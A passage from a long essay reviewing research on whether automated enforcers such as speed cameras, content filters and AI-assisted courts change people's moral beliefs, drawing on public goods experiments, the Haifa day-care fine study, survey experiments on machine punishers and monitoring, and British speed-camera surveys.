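Punishment alone raised contributions while it lasted, but afterwards they fell below where they had started. Messages alone quickly raised contributions, but the effect faded as members noticed others ignoring the messages. When groups had both, contributions rose further, and in the last ten rounds they still averaged slightly more than in the first ten. Groups that could only punish did so more than five times as often as groups with both, apparently because the people they punished had to work out by trial and error what was wanted.

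Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people learn a norm from being told it, and that punishment keeps the norm prominent in their minds. The results fit this, but they measure only behaviour. Members may have kept contributing because they expected the others to, without changing what they privately thought. Contributions were also falling in every set of groups during the last ten rounds, so the combined treatment may only have delayed the decline. Each treatment had just twelve groups, and Andrighetto and colleagues mention a contrary result from Janssen and others (2010), who found that cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Participants in that experiment could talk freely and vote on whether to have punishment, which may account for the difference.

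### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence that a penalty can make behaviour worse comes from private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child collected late. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pick-ups at ten centres for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled the fine after twelve weeks. The averages below come from the published figures for each centre.

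| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled after parents began to be fined for late pickup, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. People usually cite this as an example of crowding out. Before the fine, parents saw the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the teacher's time into a service with a price, and parents bought as much of it as they wanted. To explain why parents didn't become punctual again, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

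They also offer an explanation in which nobody's morals change. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late. Before the fine, parents might have feared that the centre would expel their child if they were late repeatedly. A 10-shekel fine suggested that the manager planned nothing worse, and parents could not unlearn this when the fine ended. Lateness rose gradually over the first three or four weeks of the fine, as it would if parents were testing how far they could go. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not tell from their data which account was right. They counted late parents but did not ask them whether being late was wrong.

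Two details matter for automated enforcers. The fine failed even though parents knew that the centre would notice every late pick-up. The notice on the board mentioned that some parents had been coming late, stated the charge and explained how to pay it, but didn't say that lateness was unfair to the teachers. In the terms of the Valencia experiment, this was a small punishment without much of a message. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

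The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, complained that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results too readily, and used the day-care paper as his example. Gneezy and Rustichini ran the study again with changes he had suggested, including letting him telephone the managers to check. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that lateness again rose under the fine, and this time rose significantly further after the fine ended. Records for each family showed that the increase was largest among those who had already been late most often. This seems to favour the account without moral change, since one would expect crowding out to be clearest in parents who had felt they ought to be on time. It does not settle the matter, because the families who were often late may also have had the most to gain from a cheap extra half-hour.

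Evidence from outside the original team is weaker. Other researchers described the day-care case to online respondents as a hypothetical. Respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and their answers returned to the starting point once the imaginary fine ended. There was very little sign that the fine had crowded out social motives. Survey answers have no real consequences, and parents in a hurry may behave differently, so the result does not refute the Haifa studies, but the effect looks less general than its fame suggests. In a review chapter on *A Fine is a Price*, Imas (2021) says only that fines and rewards can potentially backfire by reducing people's motivation. The size of a payment can also matter a lot. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students offered no payment.

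### People who follow rules without being made to

A removal test means little unless we know how many people would have followed the rule if nobody had ever enforced it. That number can be high. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) asked online participants to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants began with a dollar and lost five cents every second. They were told that the rule was to wait for green, which took twelve seconds, and that they would earn most by going straight through. Nobody was watching, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and did not affect anyone else. Depending on the version of the task, 55 to 70 per cent waited, giving up about half of their possible earnings.

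Participants followed the rule partly because of what they believed about others. In a separate group playing the paid coordination game, nearly 80 per cent rated waiting as very socially appropriate, so people perceived an injunctive norm even for this pointless rule. Gächter and colleagues also asked people what they would do if various shares of others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. About 23 per cent would wait in every case, and roughly 30 per cent would wait only if enough others waited or disapproved of not waiting.

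The 23 per cent seem to respect rules in general rather than hold a conviction about this one, since few people can believe that crossing a drawn traffic light is wrong in itself. They would presumably stop waiting as soon as the experimenter withdrew the rule. When a driver keeps to the limit after a camera has gone, the reason may be the same general respect for rules, which the driver had before anyone installed the camera.

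The researchers then added a penalty. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, participants read that the computer would inspect their decision with a certain probability and take all their earnings from the task if they had broken the rule. In these versions, breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. The donation alone raised compliance from 55 to 61 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance of inspection barely raised it further, to 62 per cent, while a 90 per cent chance raised it to 78 per cent.

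The share of people who said they would wait whatever others did or thought also rose, from about 26 per cent with no donation or penalty to 57 per cent under near-certain inspection. People follow moral norms in Bicchieri's sense unconditionally too, but here a penalty produced the unconditional answers, because someone who will almost certainly lose everything by crossing early has no need to know what others are doing. About 6 per cent said they would break the rule in every case, even under near-certain inspection. Gächter and colleagues suggest that this may have been defiance, which would make it the closest thing in their data to resentment of control.

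Seeing others break the rule reduced compliance, but seeing them follow it did not significantly increase it. In a second attempt at the task, 77 per cent of people waited when they were alone. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about 8 points, and when all six visible participants broke the rule, it fell to 55 per cent. People who had seen violations were also more likely to break the rule later, when alone again. In a further test with 490 people, seeing violations also weakened the perceived injunctive norm, making rule-breaking seem less socially inappropriate. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more of it. An enforcer that keeps violations out of sight could therefore protect a norm without persuading anyone that the norm is right.

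These rates come from an artificial task that mostly demands patience. The supplement describes a repeat in 2021 in which only 25 per cent followed the rule. The researchers set it aside because many participants appeared to be hiding their location and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. That seems fair, but the low rate also shows how much such figures can depend on who takes part.

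### Readiness to confront others

If a mandate turned into conviction, people living under it might become more willing to object when others ignored it. Mulder, Kurz and colleagues (2024) looked for this in four sets of survey data covering 3,156 people, reported in *The presence of laws and mandates is associated with increased social norm enforcement*. Americans were more willing to tell off someone who texted while driving if their state had banned it for longer. Health workers were more willing to press colleagues to get a flu vaccination if their employer required it. The other two surveys followed the same people over time. After the Netherlands cut its motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 km/h in 2020, drivers' willingness to challenge a friend who still drove at 130 rose from 3.09 to 3.21 on a seven-point scale. When Britain made masks compulsory on public transport, willingness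 to confront a friend without one rose from 3.87 to 4.34.

The British increase came almost entirely from people who had not worn masks before the mandate, whose average rose from 2.34 to 3.51. Those who already wore masks barely changed. If the mandate had only given people the confidence to speak up, it should also have emboldened those who already favoured masks. Mulder and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a sign that some people had internalized the norm. They may be right, but someone who wears a mask reluctantly could give the same answer out of annoyance at a friend who gets away without one. The number of new mask-wearers was also small, since only 179 people completed both surveys.

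The effects are slight. Mulder and colleagues estimate a 53 to 58 per cent chance that a random person under a mandate is more willing to confront others than a random person without one, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They measured intentions, and people confront others far less often than they say they will. In field studies of littering that they cite, only 4 to 10 per cent of people spoke up, but in a study on trains by Przepiorka and Berger, about half did when someone broke the norm of silence. That study found no difference between carriages with and without a "silence" sign, though its samples were small. News and the pandemic itself could also have moved opinion between Mulder and colleagues' surveys. They compared places and times with and without a rule, so their data can't show whether stricter enforcement would have made a difference. In the texting data, the size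 of the fine did not predict willingness to confront.

### Which of these conditions a machine could meet

Enforcement had a lasting effect on cooperation in two of these experiments. In France, people had got used to partners who cooperated, and in Valencia the punishment had come with a stated standard and usually a reason. The day-care fine was small and came with little explanation, and parents could treat it as the price of being late. None of these studies measured people's private moral judgements before and after enforcement. They therefore identify conditions under which good behaviour outlasts a penalty, and conviction is one possible reason it does.

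An automated system can make good conduct more common, and that may be enough to start a chain of reciprocity. A filter that hides insults on a forum may not have this effect, because members read fewer insults without anyone having chosen to be kind to them, and those who know about the filter may give one another no credit. With a speed camera, drivers still decide for themselves whether to slow down.

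Machines excel at detecting nearly every violation, which makes it harder for people to discover that others follow a rule sincerely. An operator could make this easier by enforcing a speed limit on some roads and openly leaving others unwatched, so that drivers could see how many people keep to the limit there. This would reduce compliance somewhat, and in a community where few people accept the rule, what drivers saw would be discouraging. Galbiati and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that the right strength of enforcement depends on the values people already hold.

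Automated systems can easily attach a reason to a penalty, and some platforms already send one when they remove a post. The students in Valencia, however, received their messages from people who would be hurt by a low contribution, had contributed to the pot themselves, and could give up their own tokens to punish. A computer-printed notice of a fine can contain the same sentence, but people may not read disapproval into it.

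## Does a machine's verdict carry moral weight?

A driver who gets a speeding fine from a police officer has met someone who thinks she drove badly. A driver who gets the same fine from a camera has met nobody. If the officer's disapproval is what makes a fine more than a bill, the camera's fine should do less to change what drivers think is right. The argument has four steps:

1. A sanction teaches a moral norm by conveying condemnation.
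2. Condemnation needs someone who condemns.
3. People do not see a machine as condemning anyone.
4. So a machine's sanction teaches less than a person's.

The conclusion compares machines with human enforcers, so it also depends on human enforcers conveying condemnation, which they don't always do.

### Whether a sanction has to condemn

In the 1960s, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express condemnation, from penalties such as parking tickets, which largely do not. Most automated sanctions look like penalties. A traffic warden who issues a parking ticket hardly condemns anyone, so little moral teaching would be lost if a camera took over the job. Automation is more likely to remove moral teaching where a human enforcer would have expressed disapproval, as a forum moderator might when deleting a cruel joke.

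The Valencia and day-care experiments fit the idea that condemnation matters, since behaviour held up better after punishment with a message than after a fine without reproach. But the Valencia messages stated a standard as well as implying disapproval, so the stated standard, rather than the condemnation, may have made the difference.

People can also learn that something is wrong without anyone being punished. In Kara-Yakoubian's experiments, participants judged an act more harshly just because they read that it was illegal. The legal scholar Bert Huang found that knowing the law can influence people's intuitions about the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to turn a runaway train and sacrifice one person to save more. The law can still have this influence when a machine enforces it. The argument therefore shows at most that a machine's sanction lacks one of several ways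 of changing moral beliefs.

### Who has to do the condemning

Writing about judges contains the fullest defence of the claim that condemnation needs a condemner. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery (2026) asks whether AI-written law could have the authority of human law even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. One argument he reviews is that a judge has to treat reasons as her own, answer for her decision and be open to persuasion, and that AI can do none of this. The argument draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room and uses a rulebook to match incoming Chinese characters with outgoing ones. The replies look fluent, but the person understands none of them. Similarly, a system could produce the sentence "that was cruel" without finding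 anything cruel.

Avery presents this argument without fully endorsing it. He notes that if human consciousness is a kind of illusion, as Daniel Dennett suggested, an AI's lack of it may matter less. He also cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy whoever passes judgement under the law should also be subject to it. A speed camera plainly doesn't meet this condition, which doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

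In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026) argues that law at its best helps people see others as individuals whose lives matter, partly because judges have to respond to the particular person in front of them. She thinks automated judgement threatens this even if its verdicts are correct, though she also suggests ways AI might help. Her argument is philosophical, and she offers no data. It also seems weaker for minor offences, since an overworked clerk issuing a routine fine doesn't consider the driver's personal circumstances either.

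Even if condemnation must come from a person, that person need not be present. Smokers understand that whoever put up a "no smoking" sign disapproves of smoking there. Legislators chose the speed limit that a camera enforces, and they may have condemned speeding when they did so. This reasoning applies less well to a filter that decides whether a joke is demeaning. People wrote the general rule, but perhaps nobody has ever judged that joke or one much like it. If the filter's operator would have found the joke harmless, removing it doesn't convey any person's condemnation.

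### What people see behind the machine

Moral learning depends on whether people think a machine is condemning them, which is a separate question from whether it can. Older research suggests that people see little thought or feeling behind a machine's behaviour. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reviews brain-imaging studies in which people made less effort to infer mental states when playing games against computers than against humans. Unfair offers from computers also produced a weaker response than unfair offers from humans in a brain region associated with negative emotion. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites findings that people are more likely to lie and cheat when they believe they are dealing with a machine. The weaker response to unfair offers suggests that a reproach from a machine may also upset people less than one from a person.

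Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, tested how people respond to machines that punish. In one of five online studies, a "helper" chose whether to share money with someone who had none. If the helper kept everything, a "punisher", either a human or a bot, could give up a quarter of their own money to destroy half of the helper's. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the punisher. Humans who had punished selfishness earned 21 percentage points more trust than those who had not. For bots, the gain was 19 points, and the researchers found no credible evidence of a difference between humans and bots.

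A preliminary study with 299 people may explain why. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants mostly disagreed that bots want money (an average of 26) but tended to agree that bots behave as if they do (65). Similarly, people might think that a bot feels no disapproval of selfishness but still treat its punishment as upholding a norm against selfishness.

Replacing people with bots made a much bigger difference when the bot was the one in need. Only 59 per cent of helpers shared with a bot, compared with 86 per cent who shared with a human, and the share of participants who cited principles such as morality to explain their decisions fell from 47 to 21 per cent. Moral thinking in this game seems to have depended more on who stood to lose than on who punished, and speed cameras protect people. However, Makovi and colleagues measured the trust of onlookers and did not test whether helpers punished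 by a bot came to think that selfishness was wrong.

Defenders of automated enforcement can also reply that people attribute a machine's verdict to the institution behind it. Some evidence supports this. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), an online experiment with 1,198 people, found that participants treated a machine more generously, and returned its favours more, when they knew a human would receive its earnings. *Feeling watched* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, used interviews, surveys and an experiment to study how people think about the collection of their personal data. They felt watched by their devices and apps but believed companies were ultimately in control.

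But people may not think well of the institution they see. The most common belief in Zhang's interviews was that companies do everything they can to collect data for money. Someone who believes this about a platform might think it removed a post to keep advertisers happy, and so see no moral condemnation in the removal. This is a guess, because Zhang studied advertising rather than rule enforcement. People might be more likely to see moral condemnation in a fine they attribute to an elected parliament.

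### When AI helps to make the law

*AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports the results most often cited for the view that machine verdicts lack moral weight. They come from a survey and two experiments on what Avery calls law's "halo", which consists of the law's moral authority, its influence on people's moral beliefs, and what it conveys about the beliefs of others. In one scenario, a court interprets a statute on the use of a public park. Some participants read that the court relied only on its own deliberation, others that it used AI for research, and others that AI did the research and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved. The text of the ruling was the same in every version.

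When AI had done both the research and the drafting, participants rated the ruling significantly lower on all three parts of the halo. The drop was smaller when AI had only done the research. In the second experiment, participants likewise trusted statutes drafted without AI most, followed by those drafted with AI's help and those drafted by AI alone. In his later essay, Avery calls the differences significant but does not give their size, so it is hard to tell how much they would matter outside an experiment.

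Two features of the design limit what the results imply about enforcers. First, participants rated how capable a ruling seemed of shaping moral beliefs, and people may be poor judges of what influences them. Avery did not test whether the AI-drafted ruling changed fewer minds about the park. Second, he compared a court that used AI with a court that had no help. A judge who signed an opinion written entirely by a junior clerk might also lose moral authority, so part of the drop may be a reaction to delegation rather than to machines.

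*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, a nationally representative survey experiment in Kenya, avoids this second problem by comparing a machine assistant with a human one. Its 2,246 participants each read four short cases. In one, a man named Martin rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although the law forbids riding there. The court decides whether he broke the rule, guided by research from either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program". Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

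Decisions based on the computer's research averaged 3.49, and those based on the human's averaged 3.51. A statistical comparison favoured no difference by about 25 to 1. The court's ruling mattered more, with rulings that followed the law's purpose averaging 3.59 and those that followed its literal text averaging 3.40. The computer did slightly worse in one of the four cases, which concerned a ban on sleeping in a train station.

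The Kenyan result conflicts with Avery's finding that even using AI for research weakens the halo. Delegation could explain the conflict, as could differences between the countries or the questions. Someone can consider a court's decision legitimate, meaning the court was entitled to make it, without giving it any moral authority. The phrase "special computer program" may also have sounded more modest than "AI". In both studies, a human court still issued the ruling, and neither study measured participants' own moral beliefs about the conduct.

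Above all, both studies concern how people make or interpret law, but an automated enforcer usually applies a rule that humans have already made. If a law gets its halo from being written by humans, as Avery believes, a speed limit set by a parliament should keep it when a camera enforces the limit. His results are more worrying for a platform that lets AI both write and apply its rules.

### Machines that check settled rules

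People may find a machine more acceptable when it only applies a moral rule that others have settled. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five studies. In the first four, participants read about a company that had appointed either an AI system or a human to check that it met ethical standards, for example in its factories. They rated how likely they were to buy from the company on a seven-point scale. In the banking study, the rating also included how appropriate they found the checker's actions.

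| What participants read about | AI checker | Human checker |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes (259 people) | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk (203 students) | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts (193 students) | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| A bank (299 people) | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Shoes, nothing known against the checker | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Shoes, checker had earlier put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The last two rows come from a single study of 601 people. Nyilasy and colleagues think that people prefer the AI because they suspect it less of ulterior motives, and in the bank study participants did suspect it less. But the AI's advantage stayed about the same when participants learned that the checker had a record of putting profit first, which suggests that lower suspicion isn't the whole explanation. The scenarios also stressed the financial temptation to cut corners, which gave participants a reason to distrust a human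 in particular.

In the fifth study, 302 people used a slider to rate whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (fully favouring the human) to 100 (fully favouring the AI). The average was 47 for applying existing rules and 34 for deciding what the rules should be. People were therefore more open to AI applying rules than setting them, but on average they did not favour it over a human in either role.

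These participants were consumers judging a company, and nobody was checking their own conduct, but their reasons are still relevant to moral learning. Someone punished by a human moderator can dismiss the verdict by blaming the moderator's spite or prejudice. This is harder to do with a machine, which seems to have no motives. But without motives, a machine also seems unable to care whether people behave well. The belief that makes a machine look impartial may therefore make it hard to see its verdicts as condemnation.

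### Choosing who punishes

In one public goods experiment, people facing punishment could choose whether a human or a computer punished them. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed each round. Four members each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project, which paid every contributor half of the total. Anyone who put in fewer than 200 points had to be punished, either by the computer or by the fifth member, who never contributed.

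In one version, the computer and the human judge followed the same penalty table, so a player who contributed 100 points lost 95 either way. Another version had two tables, and the same player could lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked a table at random, while the human judge chose one. When the size of the penalty was uncertain, players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer, perhaps because they expected a human to be angry with them. If so, they thought a human punisher could condemn them in a way a computer would not.

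Players rated human and computer punishments as about equally fair, with one exception. When the human judge had chosen the milder table, players rated the penalty as fairer than the same penalty from the computer, where a mild penalty was a matter of luck. This suggests that a human sanction can convey something that a machine's cannot, although here it conveyed leniency rather than blame.

The fairness ratings are hard to interpret because the players chose their punisher. People who dislike being judged by others could avoid the human punisher, so the ratings for each punisher come mostly from players who were comfortable with it. Random assignment might have revealed a larger gap between the ratings. The players also rated only the fairness of the penalty, and may not have changed their minds about whether holding back points was wrong.

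### Being watched by a machine

Schlund and Zitek (2024) randomly assigned people in three of the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In the other, 107 people each recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered having less autonomy and resisting more when AI monitored them.

The next two experiments took place over video calls. In the first, groups drawn from 157 students thought up themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", actually an account the researchers had created, appeared to monitor them. After three minutes, the groups received a message telling them to think of more ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. Students under the supposed AI criticised the monitoring more and produced fewer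 ideas. The research assistant had met the students on the call, which might have made the human monitoring friendlier. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people and showed only a name on the screen in both conditions. The results were similar, and people under the AI also reported less autonomy. Dean (2024), in the Cornell University summary *Study: More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees*, reports that in one of these experiments more than 30 per cent of participants criticised the AI monitoring and about 7 per cent criticised the human monitoring.

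In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either AI or humans analysed their calls. They felt less autonomy under AI than under humans, and were more inclined to resist, when the purpose was to evaluate them. The difference in autonomy disappeared when the purpose was to help them improve. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to ignore context and misread them, which matters less if nothing depends on the result. They quote a student who tried to "become like a mannequin" during exams monitored by software.

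Resentment of this kind could lead to crowding out. But none of these experiments involved a moral rule. They measured attitudes to the monitoring and performance on tasks such as thinking of theme park rides.

People resisted the machine here, whereas rule-breakers in the public goods experiment often preferred it. One likely reason for the difference is that the public goods rule required no interpretation, since a player had either contributed 200 points or not, while evaluating someone's creativity or telephone manner depends on judgement and context. If so, people should object less to a camera that measures speed than to a filter that classifies language as insulting.

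### A machine in the group

Even if a machine's sanction conveys no condemnation, the machine could affect perceived norms by seeming to be a member of the group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group for a ten-round public goods game and described the bot as either a human or an AI. In each round, players received 100 tokens and saw only the group's total contribution. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, the label changed average contributions by less than half a token, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than five tokens. The label also had no significant effect on whether people cooperated with a group member in a later prisoner's dilemma, or on how socially appropriate they rated different contributions.

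The label changed neither behaviour nor perceived norms, but the experiment was a weak test of whether it could. Some bots gave all their tokens every round and others gave none, yet this difference had no significant effect on what people contributed. Players who did not react to a bot's behaviour were unlikely to react to its label. Humans were also in the majority, and nobody could punish anyone.

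When people can see what a machine does, its identity seems to matter more. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a partner before each decision and knew whether that partner was a human or an AI agent. They cooperated less with AI agents designed to be selfish or to always cooperate than with other humans, but about as much with agents designed to be fair. An automated enforcer that people regard as fair might overcome some of their reluctance too, though the agents in this study were partners and could not penalise anyone.

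### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies randomly assigned people to human or machine enforcement of the same moral rule and then measured their private beliefs about the rule. Such an experiment would be feasible on a set of online forums. Bots and human moderators both remove posts on Reddit, so both arrangements can work in practice.

Researchers could set up online forums with a rule that people disagree about, such as a ban on mocking other members' spelling. Before joining, members would rate how wrong various acts are, with the mockery hidden among them. Some forums would then have human moderators, some software and some no enforcement. Members would need to receive the same notice after the same delay, so that only the enforcer differed. The rule would also have to be clear enough that moderators and software agreed on nearly every post, or differences in accuracy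 would spoil the comparison.

Varying the notice would test the steps of the argument separately. A notice could state only that the post broke a rule, or it could add that mocking people's spelling humiliates them. If people learn from condemnation and do not attribute it to machines, the added sentence should change more minds when it comes from a moderator than from software. If the reason itself persuades, it might work equally well from either. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that chatbots' advice on everyday moral dilemmas was as persuasive as human advisers', although participants trusted the humans more. Another version could mention that the forum's members had voted for the rule. If people attribute verdicts to the institution behind the machine, this should narrow any gap between software and moderators.

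After a few months, the researchers would end enforcement, tell everyone, and wait several weeks. They would then measure behaviour by counting mocking posts, perceived norms by paying members for accurate guesses about what others approve of, and moral belief by repeating the private ratings. The survey should appear to come from someone unconnected with the forum, so that members do not just repeat the forum's rules.

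The experiment would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. A small difference of 0.2 would require about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 about 1,600. Members of a forum also influence one another, so researchers would have to randomise whole forums rather than individuals, which would raise the total further.

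## What speed cameras did to drivers' attitudes

Nobody has run such an experiment on the roads, but speed cameras are the longest-running case of automated enforcement on a whole population. They came into use in England and Wales in 1992, and researchers began surveying drivers about them within about a year. Cameras clearly made speeding seem riskier. There is much less evidence that they made it seem wrong, partly because researchers rarely asked drivers about that.

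*The effects of speed cameras* (Corbett and Simon, 1999), the largest early study, used 12 postal surveys of 6,879 drivers in total between 1993 and 1996. The researchers also interviewed 105 of these drivers in depth. All five sites were urban roads with a 30 mph limit and a history of speed-related accidents. In Surrey, the researchers surveyed drivers before a camera arrived and again two, six and eight months after it began operating. The Hampshire site had camera warning signs but no cameras. Surveys in Northumbria and the West Midlands tested publicity campaigns, and everyone surveyed in the Thames Valley had paid a fine after a camera caught them.

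### Four ways to drive past a camera

Corbett and Simon sorted drivers into four types by how they said cameras affected their speed. The figures below come from 3,440 drivers in four of the surveys.

| Type | What they said they did | Favourable to cameras overall | Thought cameras made accidents less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformers | Kept close to the limit, as they had before cameras | 69% | 67% |
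| Deterred | Slowed down along the whole road because of cameras | 65% | 70% |
| Manipulators | Slowed at the camera, then sped up | 54% | 53% |
| Defiers | Drove well above the limit throughout | 58% | 45% |

Conformers made up 29 to 54 per cent of each sample, and the deterred 36 to 61 per cent. Manipulators made up at most 14 per cent and defiers at most 7 per cent. The researchers chose drivers by their speed to get enough of each type, so these shares do not describe British drivers in general.

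Conformers are the most likely to believe in the limit, but they said they kept to it before the cameras came, so the cameras can't have persuaded them. Many also counted speeds above the limit as keeping to it. Some told interviewers that they drove at 35 to 40 mph in a 30 mph zone because they didn't like breaking the law. The deterred did respond to cameras, but they said they kept close to the limit either to avoid being caught or because they didn't know where the camera was, and both reasons suggest fear of a penalty. Manipulators sped up again within a few hundred metres of passing a camera, which showed that they did not feel bound by the limit when nothing was checking their speed. Defiers may have rejected the limit, or just thought the camera was empty.

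Oddly, most manipulators approved of cameras. Many felt that they drove safely above the limit, and 70 per cent of those interviewed thought the limit on their road was too low. One remarked that "everyone thinks they're not part of the problem". A person can therefore sincerely support a rule and even its enforcement while believing that it is meant for worse drivers.

When Corbett and Simon questioned some of the same people again months later, 17 to 34 per cent of the deterred drivers called themselves conformers. These drivers may have internalized the speed limit and forgotten that a camera first made them slow down. But 21 to 27 per cent of conformers now called themselves deterred, and the researchers suspected that people found the question confusing.

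### Slower, and more afraid of being caught

Before the Surrey camera arrived, 37 per cent of drivers said they usually kept to the limit on that road. Two months after it began operating, 65 per cent did, and after eight months, 66 per cent did. The share who thought they would probably be caught if they regularly drove there at more than 45 mph rose from 66 to 91 per cent. The share who viewed cameras favourably barely changed, from 64 per cent beforehand to 66 per cent after eight months.

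Compliance and perceived risk both rose. Whether moral beliefs changed is unknown, because the attitude questions were about cameras, not speeding. Drivers said whether they agreed, for instance, that cameras catch dangerous drivers or that cameras are a new way to harass motorists. Someone could come to think speeding is wrong without changing any of these answers.

The speeds that drivers reported may also be too low. Among drivers whom the researchers had recorded at 38 mph or more, between 80 and 98 per cent gave a lower usual speed in the questionnaire. A single recording may not reflect a driver's usual speed, but percentages this high suggest that many drivers understated how fast they drove.

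In Hampshire, warning signs alone had nearly the same effect as a camera. The share of drivers who thought they would be caught rose from 70 to 87 per cent. The share keeping to the limit rose from about two-fifths to two-thirds, then fell to three-fifths after six months. The threat of a penalty probably explains most of the effect, although some interviewees said the signs simply reminded them to check their speed.

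About one in five drivers in both Surrey and Hampshire said they also slowed down where there was no sign of a camera. Many of these drivers seem to have feared being caught even there, so their slowing down is weak evidence that they had accepted the limit. In the follow-up surveys, people who thought the risk of being caught had risen were about twice as likely as others to have slowed down on camera-free roads. In Northumbria, for example, 33 per cent of those who saw a higher risk on the survey road had slowed down on other main roads without cameras, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw no change.

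The best sign that beliefs changed comes from the interviews. A quarter of interviewees said that cameras had strengthened their belief that higher speeds cause more accidents, usually because a camera or a fine had made them think about it. This is a factual belief, but it could give someone a new reason to think speeding is wrong. However, the interviewers had asked about this belief directly, and few people could explain what had convinced them.

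### What a fine changed

The Thames Valley sample consisted of 594 drivers caught by a single camera in Didcot. Only 26 per cent said they had usually kept to the limit there before the fine, but 87 per cent said they did so afterwards. Nearly everyone who had slowed down gave penalty points on their licence as a reason, almost two-thirds mentioned the fine, and just over half mentioned embarrassment, even though the penalty came from a machine and few other people need have known about it. The 54 per cent of the sample who said they hadn't realised they were speeding mentioned embarrassment more often than the rest, perhaps because they had missed a standard they already held.

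Of the fined drivers in this sample, 53 per cent were favourable to cameras, against 60 to 68 per cent in the other surveys, and 60 per cent agreed that cameras were an easy way to make money out of motorists. The researchers had no answers from before the fines, so these drivers may have been more cynical to begin with. Corbett and Simon also cite an experiment by De Waard and Rooijers (1994), in which drivers fined for speeding reported lower speeds than speeding drivers who were not fined, but both groups kept their positive attitudes to speeding. This result bears more directly on moral norms than opinions of cameras do, although drivers can like speeding without thinking it morally acceptable.

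*Speeding drivers' attitudes and perceptions of speed cameras in rural England* (Blincoe, Jones and colleagues, 2006) applied the same four types to people prosecuted for speeding in Norfolk. Conformers, who said they never exceeded limits despite their recent prosecution, were the least likely to say it had deterred them, perhaps because they already saw themselves as law-abiding. Deterred drivers were the most likely to have sped by accident and to say they would avoid doing it again. In both groups, a fine could correct a lapse without changing the driver's principles.

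Manipulators and defiers tended to say they had broken the limit on purpose, and many did not regard speeding as a serious offence. Manipulators often admitted that braking for cameras and speeding up again was dangerous, but did not apply this to their own driving. Across the sample, prosecution left many people distressed and angry at cameras, mainly because they thought they were more skilled than other drivers. They also saw speeding as widespread and normal, and a private fine does nothing to correct this perceived descriptive norm. Blincoe and colleagues surveyed only people who had been prosecuted, so we may learn little from their results about drivers who slowed down without being fined.

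### Learning where the cameras are

If years of slowing down for cameras had convinced drivers that they ought to obey the speed limit, deterred drivers should gradually have become conformers. In 2003, Corbett and Caramlau put the same question about driving style to 1,133 drivers at London petrol stations (*Gender differences in responses to speed cameras*, 2006).

| Type | Men, 1994–5 | Men, 2003 | Women, 1994–5 | Women, 2003 |
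|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformers | 44% | 43% | 42% | 56% |
| Deterred | 45% | 15% | 48% | 16% |
| Manipulators | 7% | 39% | 6% | 25% |

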